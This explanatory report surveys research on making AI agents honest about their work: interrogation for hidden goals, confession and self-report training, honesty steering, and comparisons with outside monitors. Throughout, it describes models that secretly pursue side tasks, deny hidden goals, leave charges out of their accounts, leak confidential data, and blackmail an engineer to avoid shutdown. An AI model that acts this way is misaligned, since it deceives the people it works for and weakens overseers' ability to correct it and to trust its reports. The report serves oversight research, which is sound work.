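Interrogations worked best when they began with a multiple-choice question and became more open later. Asking "What is your secret objective?" without that first question led to more denials and refusals. Questions about harm worked least well, partly because some of the goals, such as booking overpriced flights, were undesirable but not obviously harmful. If an owner asked "Did you cause any harm?", an agent might likewise not mention the e-mails.

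### Why did the honesty carry over?

To make the model honest, the method had to teach it to give wrong answers as well as to admit them. Li and colleagues also trained a model only on the admissions, with the wrong answers already written into the conversation. That model revealed no details of its hidden goal on any task, and on two tasks it was much less likely to admit that it had one.

Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, thinks this happened because GPT-4.1 was already honest about wrong answers that someone else had put into the conversation, so training on the admissions had no dishonesty to correct. Training it to give wrong answers itself also made it worse at admitting them. When Li and colleagues trained only the first reply, the accuracy of the second fell from 99% to 72% (guessing would give 50%). The full method therefore created a tendency to misreport and then trained it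 away. In Marks's view, this kind of training works and carries over to unfamiliar settings, but only if it takes place where the model would otherwise have been dishonest.

A developer would therefore gain little from training agents to report on easy jobs that they already report correctly. The useful examples are jobs where an agent would leave something out, perhaps because admitting it would lower its score.

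Li and colleagues also examined what happens when a model is sincerely wrong. They chose very hard questions that GPT-4.1 got wrong in all ten attempts, mostly with the same answer. One version of the training taught the model to call this answer false, and most of the benefit disappeared, because the statement was correct but contradicted what the model appeared to believe. Another version taught the model to call its wrong answer true and the right answer false, and much of the benefit returned. The model carried over a habit of saying what it believed more than one of saying what was true.

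This complicates the use of outside records to grade accounts. If the shop's agent never saw its sub-agent's $30 order, then $139 is its honest total. A developer who penalizes that figure and rewards $169 is training the agent to state an amount it has no reason to believe. The experiment used exam questions, so the parallel is only suggestive, but showing the agent the sub-agent's log before asking for the total would be safer. Any remaining gap between its total and the records would then be better evidence of how honest the agent is.

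The method has drawbacks. Few owners would want an agent that has learned to give false answers, even though its scores on three difficult tests of science, mathematics and general knowledge did not drop significantly. The trained model also followed its system instructions less often when a user contradicted them (61% of the time, down from 72%). Those instructions included the order to keep the goal secret, so some of the apparent honesty may be disobedience. Li and colleagues think disobedience contributed to the result but was probably not the main cause.

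One way around these problems is to leave the working agent unchanged and train a separate copy to do the reporting. Li and colleagues gave the trained model records of runs by ordinary GPT-4.1 and questioned it as if the work were its own. It detected hidden goals slightly less well than in its own runs, revealed fewer details, and was more easily misled by an innocent cover story. It still did far better than the untrained model.

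### Honesty training in general

Training a model to confess may not be the best way to make it honest. In *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models*, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) compared several techniques in five settings where models say things they believe to be false. Fine-tuning on general examples of honesty raised the average rate of honest answers from 27% to 65%. Training on self-reports of deception raised it to 52%, according to Marks, whose group ran the study. These are large improvements, but with either method the model was still dishonest in at least a third of cases in these settings, which were designed to make it lie.

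Wang and colleagues also asked models separately to judge whether their own statements were lies. The models rated a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest statement 82% to 88% of the time. Even models that had learned to lie could often recognize their lies when asked, which is encouraging for a principal who plans to question an agent after a job.

There is some doubt about what such experiments measure. According to Marks, three of the five settings used models that researchers had deliberately trained to lie. *Did you lie?*, by Cooney, Africa and Irving, shows that existing models of this type often don't believe the opposite of what they say. This makes earlier results on lie detection hard to interpret, because a model that learned to believe a false statement during training is mistaken rather than lying. Cooney and colleagues built 13 new test models whose hidden beliefs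 they could verify in the models' written reasoning.

Marks's group also tried to give the model a separate, labelled part of its output that would contain only honest statements, an approach that would suit a running account well. Models' written reasoning already works a little like this. A model may plan a deception openly in its reasoning and then hide it in its answer, because training has never rewarded concealment in the reasoning. If the account had its own protected section, an agent might keep it honest even after other training had taught it to flatter the user.

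So far this has not clearly worked. The researchers trained models to write in a distinctive style in the honest section. They also trained models to lie in ordinary replies while answering the same questions truthfully in that section. Neither method did better than making the model more honest in general and adding the label afterwards, and lies from the ordinary replies also appeared in the honest section. Marks still expects someone to get the idea to work, though less easily than he first thought. Until then, a developer can't assume that an agent will be more truthful in a file called "impact account" than in its other messages.

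Another technique changes the model's internal activity while it runs, without retraining it. *restoring model alignment via honesty activation steering* reports that strengthening a pattern of activity associated with honesty raised the rate of honest answers from 53.6% to 81.2% in models instructed to be dishonest, and from 46.2% to 79.4% in models that had become dishonest through other harmful training. Wang and colleagues had earlier found that prompting and fine-tuning worked better than this kind of steering, so the newer result may come from improvements in the method. A developer could in principle apply the steering only while the agent writes its account, but these experiments did not involve accounts of work.

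### Reporting at the moment of action

All of these methods depend on what a model says when someone questions it. Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026), in *Training agents to self-report misbehavior*, instead trained agents to report covert misbehaviour while it was happening, by calling a tool named report_scheming(). They prepared the training data in three steps:

1. They ran agents in 45 invented environments, with instructions to complete a user's task and secretly pursue another one. After filtering, this produced about 400 pairs of contrasting runs for each model.
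2. A labeller with the full description of the task identified each tool call that served the secret task, and the researchers inserted a call to the reporting tool beside it.
3. They fine-tuned the model on the edited runs, so that it learned to make the report as part of the same pattern of behaviour.

Lee and colleagues aimed to instil a narrow habit, calling one tool after one kind of act, rather than to make the model more honest or change its goals. They expected this to be easier than instilling a general value. Their approach relies on language models' tendency to continue familiar patterns, which developers find hard to remove.

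They tested the agents in 15 new environments, which included writing code, administering computers and doing simulated office work. The typical test run had 39 to 51 tool calls, about twice as many as in training. Their main measure was the rate of undetected successful attacks:

P(attack succeeds) × P(undetected | attack succeeds)

An attack here means completing the secret task. If agents succeeded in 60% of runs and reported nine out of ten of those successes, the rate of unreported attacks would be 60% × 10%, or 6%.

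| Model | Undetected successful attacks before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 56% | 6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 33% | 14% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 41% | 9% |

GPT-4.1 completed the secret tasks about as often as before, so the measure fell because its reports improved, not because it had stopped attacking or become worse at it. The agents made almost no false reports in runs without misbehaviour.

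Lee and colleagues compared the method with an outside monitor, an untrained copy of GPT-4.1 that read the agents' actions. Even when they allowed the monitor false alarms in 5% of honest runs, it missed 38% to 46% of the attacks that the agents reported. The reports were most useful when each action looked normal by itself, as when an agent kept choosing expensive flights. The monitor did as well as the reports, or better, when a single action revealed the attack, such as downloading malicious software. The reports became less reliable under adversarial prompting, and they worked best when combined with outside monitoring.

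Training agents to ignore malicious instructions also made them stop following most harmless instructions that resembled a side task, with compliance falling from 97% to 4%. In the shop, such an agent might skip an instruction to back up the catalogue before editing it. Training agents to report didn't cause this problem.

The habit also carried over to misbehaviour that nobody had asked for. In one set of tests, an agent with a broad goal managed a company's e-mail, discovered that an executive wanted to replace it, and had a chance to stop him by harmful means such as blackmail. In one run, the agent forwarded confidential information to a competitor and also called the reporting tool. Undetected misbehaviour became less common as the researchers increased the training data from 42 to 131 and then 395 pairs.

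This method is the closest of these to a running account, because the agent reports during the task and the harness logs each report like any other tool call. Lee and colleagues note that a direct question puts more pressure on a model to be honest than a habit of reporting does. They see their method as a complement to questioning the model afterwards, as Li and colleagues do, and to OpenAI's Confessions, which rewards a model's confession independently of its main answer.

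### Would the habit extend to ordinary side effects?

None of these teams tested whether a model that admits a planted fault also keeps an accurate tally of ordinary side effects, and there are reasons to doubt that it would.

In Li and colleagues' tests, the agent's instructions stated the hidden goal, so the agent only had to repeat them. Even in Lee and colleagues' tests without such instructions, the misconduct included blackmail and leaks, which are easy to recognize as wrong. The shop's agent identified nothing wrong with its e-mails to customers, so a habit of reporting scheming would not lead it to report them.

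A tally also needs correct numbers, and an agent won't learn about its sub-agent's $30 by being trained to be more honest. Even the agents that Lamb and colleagues trained to keep to a budget relied on the harness to count.

Omission is another difficulty. Much honesty research measures whether a model's answers match its beliefs, but as Anthropic points out, a model can hide a great deal without saying anything false.

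A developer could adapt Lee and colleagues' method to side effects. Agents would work through practice jobs in a copy of the shop. Software would find every charge, deletion and message in the action log and insert a reporting call with the amount beside each one. An agent trained on these runs might then file an entry every time it took such an action.

But software that can find these effects can also write the entries itself. The training would be worthwhile only if the agent also reported effects that the software had no rule for, such as a price agreed by e-mail. Only testing can show whether a trained agent would do this.

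Other recent work tries to get models to describe their own tendencies. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) starts with a model that has learned a hidden behaviour from fine-tuning and doesn't report it by default. The researchers use the same fine-tuning data to train an adapter, a small add-on that makes the model describe the behaviour. An earlier adapter method was tested on seven hidden behaviours, and its results ranged from near-perfect success to complete failure, depending on the behaviour and how the model had acquired it. The new method covered more of them and roughly halved the rate of false reports. It also revealed broad misbehaviour that was not obvious from the training data.

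Before the job, an adapter like this might reveal to the shop's owner that the agent tends to contact customers without permission, but it would not show how many e-mails the agent had sent.

### How far does alignment training generalize?

Experience with other kinds of safety training gives some idea of what to expect. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied Claude models that sometimes took harmful actions, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down, in fictional dilemmas. The team fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on several kinds of examples and measured how often it still misbehaved, averaged over three such tests:

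| Training examples | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the model behaves well | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which it also explains its values | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More of the same | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

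Training on thousands of examples of good conduct in nearly the same situation had only a modest effect, and adding the reasons for that conduct helped much more. Training on examples of a model advising users worked as well as the largest set of similar dilemmas and used less than 1/28 as much text, even though the model in those examples had no tools to misuse. The quality of the advice was crucial, and misbehaviour rose to 19% when the researchers left out a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution.

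Training on similar dilemmas improved the scores on those tests but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate, broader audits, which the table doesn't show. The model that had learned from giving advice did best in the audits. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on scenarios close to a test is risky because it hides a problem without doing much to solve it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on such dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test but misbehaved far more often than later models in unfamiliar situations.

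Training on documents about Claude's constitution together with stories about well-behaved AIs also helped. It reduced blackmail from 65% to 19% in one experiment, although the stories were not about blackmail. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. Since the constitution asks Claude to be honest about what it did and what mistakes it made, this training might also improve its accounts. Kutasov and colleagues did not measure that, and they do not claim their methods would stop a model from gaming its rewards when the training environment encourages it.

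Lindsey (2026), writing from the same company in *Interpretability team priorities update*, is more pessimistic. Lindsey reports that alignment training often carries over badly to new situations, and that attempts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behavior only in a narrow range of contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues report the methods that carried over best, after trying many that did not carry over well.

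Agents trained to give self-accounts may learn to report only the kinds of effects covered in training. A developer might train agents on catalogue jobs, find that their accounts match the bills almost perfectly, and conclude that they report honestly. A better test would train them to report purchases and deletions, then check whether they also report e-mails and subscriptions. Some of those effects should reflect badly on the agent's work. Marks similarly argues that honesty experiments in general should use settings where the untrained model gives dishonest reports. Otherwise, a better score may only mean that the model has become more thorough.

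More thorough accounts would still help the shop's owner, who wants to know about the $30 no matter why it was missing. The distinction matters more when the agent has something to hide, because an agent that reports routine charges thoroughly may still leave out the one that broke the cap.

It is also becoming harder to find out why an account is wrong. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Finding no sign of concealment in the written reasoning is therefore weaker evidence than before that the agent concealed nothing. Planted effects would still give a clear test, because evaluators can count how many appear in the account without relying on the agent's reasoning.
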